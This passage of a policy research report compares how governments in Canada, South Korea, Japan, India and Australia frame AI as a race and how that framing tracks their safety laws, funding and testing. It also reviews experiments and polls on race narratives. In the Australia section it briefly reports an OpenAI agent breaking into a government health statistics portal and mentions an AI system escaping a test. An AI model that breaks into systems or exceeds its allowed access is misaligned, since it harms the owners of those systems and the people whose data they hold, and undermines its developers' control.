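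Albanese also warned that if Australia hung back, "others will write the rules". He seems to have meant companies at least as much as states, but a lenient reader would classify the warning as a race plot. The speech would then have both a race plot and a rival state as villain. Yet Albanese used it to announce mandatory rules for large data centres and stronger protection for artists, and in November he promised a safety regulator.

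### Falling behind without an enemy

Like the earlier Belgian and Spanish strategies, the Canadian strategy attributes the country's lag to domestic problems, citing low skills and low trust. It reports that only 12 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, told the National Assembly in November 2025 that a day's delay in the age of AI would leave the country a generation behind. He accused a domestic opponent, the previous government, of wasting time and cutting research budgets. Japan's government admits that the country has lagged in AI investment and use, and in its December 2025 plan it aims to make Japan the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI.

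A government that sees low trust as the obstacle has a reason to add rules. The Canadian government makes this argument openly, writing that a country that protects its people can "move faster, not slower". Australian ministers similarly called safety and innovation complementary goals in the Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

This argument has not yet led to a Canadian law on advanced AI. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The new strategy promises laws on privacy and online safety, but according to CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*, the strategy gave no further detail on legislation to prevent AI harms.

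Carney's speech may also cast an unnamed state as a rival. He warned that AI, like payment systems and supply chains, "could be weaponised against us". Readers who remember President Trump's tariffs on Canada and his talk of making it the 51st American state will probably think of the United States. Counting that state as a third villain would lower the score to +0.25, but Carney didn't name it.

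If Carney did mean the United States, his suspicion of it made him keener to work with other governments. Canada plans to buy AI from Canadian companies first, then work with allies, and buy from other foreign suppliers only after exhausting those options. It has also started a Sovereign Technology Alliance, with Germany as the first partner, to share research, talent, investment and infrastructure. This cooperation is mostly industrial, so it does not count as a commitment on AI risk.

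A government can also describe an AI race without competing in it. In *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*, Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, said that the United States and China were in "a contest for supremacy" in AI. Against that background, he wanted Australia to become more autonomous and resilient, not to beat either country. He announced funding for an AI safety institute in the same speech.

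### What safety gets

In its 2024 budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, to create an AI safety institute. In its 2026 strategy, it also promised C$50 million, to expand the institute's work on tracking risks, research and testing models, but didn't say over how many years. "Expand" suggests new money, which would double the institute's yearly budget to C$20 million if it also covered five years. But the government may have been restating its 2024 promise, in which case the budget would stay the same.

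Ayres put the Australian sum at A$29.9 million but did not say how many years it would cover. Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The first four years average A$7.45 million each. At roughly two Australian dollars to the pound, Britain's institute gets about 16 times as much.

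Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* called the Australian institute underfunded. According to AAP's *AI on a budget*, senators heard in June 2026 that the institute would have a fraction of the funding of similar bodies overseas, but Ayres maintained that it would have comparable features.

India's figure comes from the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. It set aside 204.6 million rupees for "safe and trusted AI", or about 41 million rupees (roughly US$0.5 million) a year. One reader assigned the scores in this table as an illustration.

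| Country | Safety money per year | Main AI law | Legal duties (0 to 2) | Capacity to test (0 to 2) | International commitments (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$10m before the expansion | None | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | Blank | Promotion law, 2025 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | Blank | Framework law, in force since January 2026 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| India | ₹41m | None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | A$7.45m | None yet | 0 | 2 | 2 |

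The capacity scores are less certain than the legal ones. Australia gets 2 because ministers said in July 2026 that its institute had begun testing frontier systems. Canada, Japan and South Korea could also get 2 if joint tests with other countries' institutes counted.

Safety spending figures are missing for two of the five countries, so the data are too incomplete to test whether competitive governments spend less on safety. The Japanese and South Korean figures would be the most useful, because those two governments state the most openly competitive goals.

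### South Korea's race for third place

South Korea set its competitive goal before it passed its safety law. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced in September 2024 that the country would become one of the top three AI powers. The National Assembly passed the AI framework law in December 2024, and Lee Jae-myung kept Yoon's goal after winning the presidency in June 2025.

This goal fits the definition of a race plot awkwardly, because in a race plot coming second is a loss, and South Korea would welcome second place. But Lee, in warning about a day's delay, treats falling behind as a disaster, so a reader could reasonably record a race plot without a rival state as the villain.

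The law supports research, data centres and start-ups, and it places duties on companies. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Other duties cover "high-impact" uses, such as health care and hiring, and the labelling of AI-generated content.

Concern about competitiveness is easier to see in the law's details. The threshold is ten times the EU's, and few if any models met it when the law took effect. The largest fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), a tiny fraction of the EU's maximum. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could adjust. South Korea therefore scores 1 for legal duties, as the EU did in the year before the Commission could fine anyone. The score should rise to 2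 when the grace period ends, in January 2027 at the earliest.

South Korea passed a safety law despite its competitive goal, but that goal may have helped make the law lenient. Other possible reasons are that legislators wanted to start cautiously with a new kind of rule and that a high threshold spares foreign developers.

Japan also worried about falling behind but chose a different approach. Its 2025 law calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate and give advice, but it has no penalties. In December 2025, however, the government said it would double the staff of its AI safety institute and eventually aim for about 200 people, to match Britain. Like the United States, Japan thus combined light rules with plans for more testing capacity.

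### India's story of access

India's government presented the February 2026 summit in New Delhi under the headings of people, planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, and another covered access to computing power and other resources. In this narrative, countries without chips, data or skills would be excluded from the benefits of AI, which could happen without a rival winning or anyone intending harm.

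The IndiaAI Mission's budget closely reflects this story. Of about 104 billion rupees over five years, some 44 percent is for computing power and only 0.2 percent is for safe and trusted AI. As with the EU's gigafactories, the high cost of processors explains part of the gap. The 0.2 percent also excludes spending by the universities and other partners that India's safety institute works through, and the government may have added money since 2024.

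India has also chosen not to pass an AI law for now. Hill (2025) described the government's November 2025 governance guidelines as a way to encourage responsible adoption. One of the guidelines' principles is "innovation over restraint", which would fit the Trump administration's view of regulation, although India's government adopted it without relying on the idea of a race against China.

India is therefore the clearest evidence in this group that safety policy can be weak without a race narrative. A development narrative can make safety a lower priority even when no one argues against safety. India's summit also produced only a general declaration, so India scores 1 for international commitments despite being the host.

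An Indian official could fairly reply that the score does not measure the problem India most wanted to solve. In a country where many people lack good medical care, failing to use AI in clinics may do more harm in the next few years than the dangers that safety institutes study. The claim about race narratives concerns only those dangers.

### Australia's change of course

Australia weakened its safety plans without using a race narrative, and its narrative changed little when it later strengthened them. The government had been considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, but dropped them in the December 2025 plan. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this "a major reversal". Ayres argued that existing laws already applied to AI and that a single AI act might duplicate them. He also argued that the technology was moving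 too fast for a "set and forget" approach, but he did not argue that rules would help a rival.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* says the new institute would test models and advise ministers, while existing regulators would enforce the law.

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Australia's health department. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator to enforce binding standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. They could face fines, but the government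 has not said how large.

Australia's score for legal duties stays at 0 until Parliament passes a law, and could then rise to 2. No other government in this group has promised such a large change.

The breach explains the change better than the narrative does, because Albanese's narrative was much the same before and after it. In July he wanted Australia to shape the future "rather than letting the future shape us", and in November he wanted Australians to shape AI "rather than AI shape us". In the July speech he also warned that trying to legislate for every risk could cost the country investment. He presumably still worried about investment in November, but by then an AI system had got into a government website and the company responsible had taken three months to disclose it.

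His earlier attack on foreign monopolies may have made the regulator easier to sell, since most of the companies it would cover are foreign.

Albanese also used competition to argue for regulation, calling Australia "the first mover in this space". That is an exaggeration, because the EU's duties on the most capable models had applied for more than a year. Still, governments can compete to lead in regulation as well as in building models. In July Albanese boasted that more than 20 countries had followed, or were following, Australia in setting age limits for social media.

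### Institutes as a way into the club

Australia was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes in November 2024, more than a year before it had its own institute. In a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Ayres described the institute as a commitment Australia made in Seoul in May 2024. On 24 November 2025, eighteen months after Seoul, officials cleared a submission giving ministers an overview of the plan to set it up (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

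That order suggests membership was part of the attraction. A small institute lets a country take part in joint tests and learn other institutes' methods for much less than it would cost to develop them alone. These countries build few of the leading models, so they benefit from this cooperation regardless of the narrative about AI they use at home.

Small budgets limit what members can contribute. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan report a concern that institutes in the Global South could become "token members" without enough money and technical skill. The same could happen to a small institute in a rich country, but Australia's is active. It tests frontier systems, has research partnerships with CSIRO, the national science agency, and has finished a project on the risks of many AI agents interacting.

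Hosting international meetings brings status too, and competitive governments have been willing to do it. South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit in Seoul and hosted the network there again in July 2026. Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to start the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Both governments wanted higher standing in AI, and leading an international process was one way to get it. Their scores of 2 for international commitments may therefore reflect ambition as much as concern about risk.

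## Experiments on legislators and the public

In the countries compared above, the story and the policy usually changed at about the same time, when a new party took office or an AI system escaped from a test. This makes it hard to isolate the story's effect on policy. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read about a race with China or about something else. The two groups should be alike on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from what they read. Such experiments suggest that race stories get attention and can change some attitudes, but there is little evidence that they weaken support for safety.

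### Emails to state legislators

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, tested stories on working politicians. With a non-partisan think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States and chose at random which of six messages each one received. The messages were of three kinds:

- Narrative emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of a man named Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition.
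- Expert emails gave more neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- Control emails gave basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI. The researchers counted them as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Narratives raised engagement by about 30 percent compared with the control email, and expert information did about as well. Emails about AI's economic and geopolitical effects drew about as much engagement as emails about its social and ethical effects, regardless of the legislator's party.

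The 30 percent is a relative rise, and Schiff and Schiff's summary of the study does not give the engagement rate for the control email. If 10 percent of legislators engaged with that email, 13 percent would have engaged with the narratives. If only 2 percent did, 2.6 percent would have engaged with the narratives, or six more legislators in every thousand.

The control email also contained almost nothing about AI, so the rise may only mean that legislators would rather read about AI than about a think tank. Comparing the stories with expert information is a better test of storytelling, and the stories had no advantage in that comparison.

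The geopolitical and ethical emails had equal effects, which matters more for race narratives. If legislators cared about AI mainly because of China, the geopolitical emails should have done better. But the researchers grouped geopolitics with economics, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a race narrative. They may also have missed a small difference, since each message went to only about 1,200 people if they divided the list evenly.

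The experiment measured what gets a legislator to look at AI, which comes well before any decision about it. Clicking on a link is free and takes a second, and a member of staff may do it. Funding a testing body means taking money from something else, and a vote to regulate developers can make enemies. A click also doesn't show which policy a legislator will support. Someone who opens a story about China might later vote for safety tests, vote against them or forget the story.

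State legislators are still a useful group to study, because states write many of the American AI rules that Congress has tried to override. Legislators in states with no AI legislation were significantly more likely to engage with both stories and facts. This suggests that messages have the most effect before a government settles on a policy. It may also mean that a similar experiment would find smaller effects today, now that most legislators have heard a great deal about AI.

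### Arms-race messages and the American public

Zhang and Dafoe did ask about policy in an older experiment, published in 2019 as *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a longer study of American attitudes. They randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles, or none. The survey had a sample of 2,000, according to an appendix, *Additional data analysis results*.

| Article | Argument | Person quoted |
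|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risk | An arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The same warning about war, with an appeal to use AI for everyone's good | Stephen Hawking |

Everyone then responded to two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this worsened the arms race. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China in areas such as common safety standards, even if it had to give up some advantages.

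The articles mostly had no clear effect. The nationalist article, the closest to a race narrative, did not detectably raise support for military investment or lower support for cooperation. The exception was the risk article, which reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent. This does not necessarily mean that 27 percent of people changed sides, since some may have only agreed less strongly.

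Even the exception is uncertain. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons. If none of the articles had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5 percent test would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The result also looks fragile because the common-humanity article contained the same warning about war and had no clear effect, though Musk may have been a more persuasive messenger than Hawking, or the appeal to humanity may have distracted readers from the warning.

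The design also limits what the null results can show. Everyone, including the control group, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. The experiment therefore could not measure the effect of this race story itself, only the effect of adding an argument to it.

The most lasting result may be that people's views on cooperation and on military investment were almost unrelated. The correlation between their responses to the two statements was only −0.05, where −1 would mean that supporting one always went with opposing the other. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29 percent also wanted more military investment. The American government took much the same position in 2026, when it opened talks with China on AI risks and tightened its chip controls.

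### Reminders of the rivalry in China

The result closest to the proposed mechanism, in which fear of losing makes people accept weaker protections, is about personal data. *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) reports a randomised online experiment that reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. These reminders made people more willing to share their data with private companies and more likely to see data as a key to the success of Chinese companies in AI.

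The effect was stronger among men and people with a college education, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains it. That is plausible, but a difference between groups is only indirect evidence of a motive. The study also relied on people saying what they would share, which may differ from what they actually share.

People can give up privacy to help their country's companies, much as a government can give up safety tests. But citizens who share data are giving up their own privacy, and may consider the loss small. They might still object to a company releasing a dangerous model.

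In *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, Cheng (2026) studied how people judge domestic and foreign AI. The abstract does not name the country, but its description of a domestic hardware company under sanctions fits China. In a preregistered survey experiment, nationalist messages about a technological threat significantly reduced positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. Cheng also ran an experiment that attributed the same model to the home country, a rival power or an international open-source community, and concluded that people judge AI partly by its origin.

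If officials react the same way, a threat narrative could increase support for testing foreign models without increasing support for testing domestic ones. The American safety institute's plan to analyse Chinese models would be easy to defend to people who react this way. However, Cheng measured feelings about AI systems, and people can dislike a foreign system without wanting their government to spend money on testing it.

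### Preferences in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied far more people, but they randomised policies instead of stories. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, relied on either government or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Because these features were assigned at random, the experiment can show how much each one affected people's choices.

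A proposal that put safety first was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one that put innovation first (roughly 56 percent against 44). The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. On average, people preferred regulation by government to regulation by companies, and international to national regulation.

The two leading AI powers were the exceptions on international regulation.

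| Respondents | Safety or innovation | National or international |
|---|---|---|
| China | Leaned towards safety, but not significantly (p = 0.072) | National |
| United States | Safety | No clear preference |
| Other five countries | Safety | International |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position, as they do in trade. That fits the idea that rivalry makes cooperation less attractive, but it does not show that race narratives have this effect, because Chinese and American respondents differ from the others in many ways besides the narratives they hear. The American result also counts against a simple link between race narratives and weaker support for safety, since the United States has the bluntest official race narrative but its respondents had one of the strongest preferences for safety.

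Government positions did not closely match these preferences. Chinese officials promote the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, although Chinese respondents preferred national rules. American officials reject global governance, while American respondents had no clear view. A government's international narrative may therefore be a poor guide to what its citizens want. However, some Chinese respondents may have given the answer that seemed safest.

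In a comparison that Lundgren and Tallberg described as exploratory, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs gave safety less weight than others did. Officials who set policy usually belong to that group, so surveys of the whole public may overstate how much officials care about safety.

### American polls on safety and leading China

Polls can show whether voters would accept a government that put safety ahead of the AI race, although the answer depends a lot on the wording. Most polls cannot show how a narrative affects opinion, because every respondent answers the same question.

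Five recent polls offered Americans something like this choice. Quinnipiac University Poll ran one, published as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises one by Politico. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey of 2,702 voters by Change Research, the polling company where Swartz works. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) comes from Blue Rose Research, a firm that also tests which videos raise support for Democrats.

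| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | Oppose this | 86% to 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Reject that trade-off | Majority for stricter rules |
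| Goddard, September 2026 | Accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Do not accept it | Split |
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if companies profit less | Help companies outcompete the world, even if jobs disappear | 58% to 20% |

The Quinnipiac question did not mention China, and it had the largest majority. The Politico poll described the danger of falling behind, and opinion was divided, even though 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. An earlier poll by America's New Majority Project found that 66 percent of Americans preferred to limit rapid AI development. It also found that the prospect of China taking the lead could weaken this support, although rapid development remained a minority position.

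Mentioning China therefore seems to reduce support for safety somewhat, but comparing separate polls cannot show by how much. Change Research also asked voters to weigh losing the lead, and most still chose stricter rules. Politico published its poll a few days after President Trump's September remarks about staying ahead of China, which may have made people think more about the race. "Slow down" may also sound more drastic than "stricter rules".

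The Blue Rose question is a poor measure of support for winning the AI race, because respondents who chose winning also had to accept job losses. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a poll with a similar conflict of interest, because the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants copyright protection from AI companies, paid for it.

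Support for an AI policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, surveyed an online panel of 1,007 likely voters. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, but the description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 percent when the only alternative was a data centre with no AI rules to 38 percent when the alternative included safety rules.

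The survey also provides a rough check on whether security language helps build support for testing. Seventy-one percent of respondents supported mandatory safety tests before release, and 59 percent supported federal tests for national security. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support the security tests (65 percent to 56 percent), but 72 percent of Republicans supported the safety tests. This is weak evidence because the two proposals differed in more than their wording, but it suggests that an American politician who wants more testing may not need to talk about a foreign enemy to win over Republicans.

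Americans agree less about international cooperation than about safety rules at home. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll in which 80 percent of voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. They split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and about six in ten Republicans wanted independence. The near-even split matches the seven-country experiment, in which Americans showed no clear preference.

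### How much Americans value the lead

RAND, an American research organisation, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Of the 2,000 people surveyed, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. Ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical. RAND concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view that AI is a race the country must win.

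A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important and another 34 percent considered it somewhat important. The total of 77 percent is close to RAND's 72. Much of the apparent gap between RAND's figure and Pew's 43 percent comes from where each organisation drew the line between caring and not caring.

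Change Research found in 2025 that most voters wanted both to keep the American lead and to have stricter rules at home. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September survey in which people rated several priorities separately. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China. The parties were close on human control but further apart on competition, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Neither organisation asked people to choose between leadership and safety, so these results do not contradict the polls in which people favoured safety.

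Pew Research Center also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was and a third were unsure. Safety rules are still not unpopular in the United States, which suggests that believing a rival leads is not enough to turn people against them.

The belief could still matter within one party. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and Republican leaners said American leadership was very or extremely important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Republicans may have adopted the president's narrative, or the president may be telling them what they already thought. RAND found slight evidence that older attitudes play a part. People who knew more about AI valued American leadership more but were no more worried about a Chinese lead, which RAND took as a sign that this worry was mostly about China in general.

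### Whether politicians follow the public

If voters already hold these views, politicians may be repeating the public's story instead of shaping it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tried to find out whether politicians or the public shift first. The study used data from 2017 to 2019, including about 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify posts about innovation, ethics or international competition.

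Schiff then modelled how the number of posts changed from week to week. The table shows how much one group's posts changed from their usual level when the other group's posts rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they normally varied.

| Subject | Congress, when public posts rose | Public, when Congress's posts rose |
|---|---|---|
| All AI posts | +22.4% | +2.4% |
| Innovation | +20.2% | +1.7% |
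| Ethics | +13.1% (not significant) | +2.8% (not significant) |
| Competition | +3.7% (not significant) | +1.4% (not significant) |

On AI in general and on innovation, Congress seems to have followed the public much more than the public followed Congress. These figures compare posts within the same week, so they cannot show who posted first. Schiff also used a model that included the newspaper articles and delays of one and two weeks, and found the same pattern. In that model, public posts accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

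Neither group led the other on competition. Yet the share of Congress's AI posts that mentioned competition grew from almost nothing to about a quarter over the three years. Members of Congress must have got the competition narrative from somewhere else, and Schiff suggests they may have listened to military and foreign policy experts. Technology companies were also using the China argument in Washington by then.

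The null result on competition is weak because Congress produced only 187 posts on the subject. People who write "#AI" on Twitter are also an unusual sample of the public, likely to include many who work in technology or sell it. A scandal or a Chinese breakthrough could have prompted both groups to post, so Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation. The posts also date from before ChatGPT, when most voters probably thought very little about AI. Public opinion could now have more influence on the race narrative, or politicians could be shaping public opinion more than they did then.

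In *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, Li (2025) found that people who saw AI as beneficial and supported international cooperation also had more trust in a range of institutions, including those of rival countries. Li suggests that stories about shared benefits could narrow gaps in trust and might help governments cooperate. But people who already trust foreigners may just like such stories more. Testing this would require an experiment that assigns the stories at random.

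### The officials who set budgets

Even if all these results held today, none would show how a race narrative affects the people who decide a safety institute's funding. State legislators do not set the American institute's budget, and the emails did not ask them to set any budget. Members of the public can favour safety, leadership and lower taxes all at once and, unlike a finance ministry, do not have to set an amount for each.

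*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions with 9,000 people in nine countries, argues that the public can reasonably stand in for officials when there is no theoretical reason to expect the two groups to think differently, and that officials have not had decades of experience with AI that would set them apart. That may be right for a simple judgement about an AI system, but there are good reasons to expect officials to differ from the public on a budget. Officials see classified assessments of China, answer to ministers, hear from companies and have to defend last year's spending. They also hear the race narrative constantly, so one more speech may hardly affect them, or years of hearing it may have affected them more than any single message in an experiment could.

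A more direct test would be to give budget officials one of several briefings at random, then ask them to divide a fixed sum among computing power, research and safety testing. All the briefings would describe the same rival with the same abilities, but only some would present AI as a race. Few officials do this work, so researchers would probably have to recruit from several countries or include retired officials. The money would be imaginary, but participants would still have to decide what to cut.

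## What the cases share and where they differ

Researchers have not yet run such an experiment on budget officials, so the best evidence about real laws and budgets comes from comparing governments. The codes and scores in this table are illustrative, and one reader assigned all of them. In entries with two parts, the part before the semicolon describes a written document and the part after it describes a speech or remark.

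| Case-period | Race plot | Villains | Devil-angel score | Safety money per year | Legal duties (0 to 2) | Capacity to test (0 to 2) | International commitments (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023–2024 | Not coded | Not coded | None | About $10m | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| United States, 2025–2026 | Yes; yes | None; "negative forces" | +1; 0 | Up to $10m ($27m requested) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
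| China, 2025–2026 | No; no | None; AI itself | +1; +0.33 | Blank | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| UK under Sunak | No | Terrorists, criminals, AI itself | 0 | Blank | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| UK under Labour before Burnham | Yes | None | +1 | £66m, then £60m | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| UK under Burnham | No | AI itself, attackers | 0 | £60m, plus a share of £120m | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| EU, 2025 to July 2026 | Yes; yes | None; none | +1; +1 | Blank | 0, then 1 | 1 | 2 |
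| EU since August 2026 | No | AI itself | None | Blank | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada, 2026 | Yes; no | None; foreign suppliers, AI itself | +1; +0.43 | C$10m before expansion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan, 2025–2026 | Not coded | Not coded | None | Blank | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea, 2024–2026 | Arguable | No rival state | None | Blank | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| India, 2024–2026 | No | None | None | ₹41m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia, 2025–2026 | No; no | None; foreign monopolies, companies, extremists, "state actors" | +1; +0.11 | A$7.45m | 0 | 2 | 2 |

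The narrative entries for South Korea, India and the EU since August 2026 are less exact than the others because they come from quoted remarks and official programmes.

### Which outcomes move with the story

None of the outcomes clearly varies with race or threat narratives. International commitments score 2 in twelve of the thirteen rows, which leaves too little variation to show a relationship. This is partly because the scale gives the same score to Britain, whose institute runs joint tests with other countries, and to China, which has agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with Washington. Testing capacity differs between governments but did not change in any government with more than one row.

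Legal duties vary most. The five rows with a race plot, counting South Korea and classifying Canada by its strategy, average 0.4 if the EU gets its later score of 1. The four rows in which AI itself is a villain (China, the EU since August 2026, and Britain under Sunak and Burnham) average 1.0. This fits the claim that race narratives predict weaker commitments, but the whole gap comes from China and the EU. Without those two rows, the average for AI as a villain falls to 0, below the average for race plots. European lawmakers set the dates for the EU's legal duties in 2024, long before Ursula von der Leyen began warning about AI that improves itself, and China's rules are partly a tool of political control.

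Only five of the nine governments have a yearly figure for safety spending. Britain spends roughly $80 million, the United States $10 million, Canada $7 million, Australia $5 million and India $500,000. The United States, which has the bluntest race narrative, ranks second in total spending. It ranks fourth per resident, at about 3 cents, compared with more than a dollar in Britain and a little under 20 cents in Canada and Australia. Someone could therefore use spending per resident to argue that race narratives predict weaker safety commitments, or total spending to argue that they don't.

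The devil-angel score seems to vary more with the kind of text than with the policy. Seven written documents average +0.90, seven speeches or sets of remarks average +0.27, and no text scores below zero. The written documents include the EU's 2020 White Paper, which is too early to have its own row in the table.

Changes within a government seem to support the claim more. The US reporting duty ended as race talk grew. Britain's institute took a small cut under the growth story and got its largest known increase around the time Burnham began to warn about AI. The EU's duties became enforceable shortly before von der Leyen changed her story. All four changes go the way the claim predicts. If each were equally likely to go either way, all four would match a prediction made beforehand one time in 16.

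But for each case, this list uses whichever measure changed, and American funding and British legal duties did not change. Three of the four cases also don't show a narrative predicting a policy, because the policy or its date was set first. Only the British cut came after its narrative, and the plan containing that narrative recommended expanding the institute.

### Race with a rival, race without one, and AI as the threat

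The claim mainly concerns governments that combine a race plot with a rival-state villain. Under the strict coding rule, no coded text does.

| Story | Governments | Legal duties now |
|---|---|---|
| Race with a rival-state villain | None on a strict reading; the United States and Australia on a lenient one | 0 in both |
| Race without a rival-state villain | United States, Britain before Burnham, EU until July 2026, Canada, South Korea | From 0 to 2 |
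| Threat from AI itself | Britain under Sunak and Burnham, EU since August 2026, China in Xi's remark | From 0 to 2 |

The lenient reading relies on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warnings about China and on one sentence about "state actors" in a speech by Anthony Albanese. That is little evidence for testing a theory about national policy.

Older American documents give a better example, because the race and threat narrative appeared in them before US safety policy became stronger. Landwehr-Matlé and colleagues found both elements, a race to win and China as a threat, in American texts published up to mid-2023. A few months later Biden's administration created a reporting duty and an AI safety institute. The duty was still in force the next year when, as Rendall and colleagues note, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general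 intelligence first.

South Korea and the EU fit the claim badly because both feared falling behind and both now impose legal duties on developers of advanced AI. The second Trump administration fits it badly on testing because it requested much more money to examine dangerous abilities. On the lenient reading, Australia also fits badly because Albanese has promised binding rules for frontier companies. China might be another poor fit, since it has some of the strictest rules in the table and coding its state media instead of its diplomatic texts might show a race narrative with the United States as the villain.

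India has a weak safety policy but does not use a race narrative, so it lowers the average for the governments that are expected to have stronger safety commitments. It does not contradict the claim that governments that use race narratives have weak commitments.

### How little nine governments can prove

Suppose two of six governments had told race stories with a rival state as the villain, and those two had also ranked lowest on safety. This would be the strongest result that two cases out of six could give, but it would still miss the usual 5 percent cut-off for statistical significance. Six governments form 15 possible pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and if the stories had nothing to do with safety, each pair would be equally likely to rank lowest. Chance alone would therefore produce this pattern once in 15 times, or 6.7 percent of the time.

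Nine governments form 36 possible pairs, enough for a perfect pattern to pass a statistical test, but the actual pattern is far from perfect. On the lenient reading, the United States and Australia both tell the dangerous kind of story and both score 0 for legal duties. Six of the nine governments score 0, including these two, so 15 of the 36 pairs (42 percent) consist of governments that both score 0.

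The same two governments also score 2 for testing capacity, a score only Britain matches. Both governments score 2 in only 3 of the 36 possible pairs, so a pair chosen at random would show this result about 8 percent of the time. If anything, these two cases are better evidence that race and threat narratives go with more testing, though an 8 percent chance is too high to make that convincing either.

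Thirteen rows are not thirteen independent cases. Britain's three periods share a parliament, a civil service and an institute. A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth:

independent cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

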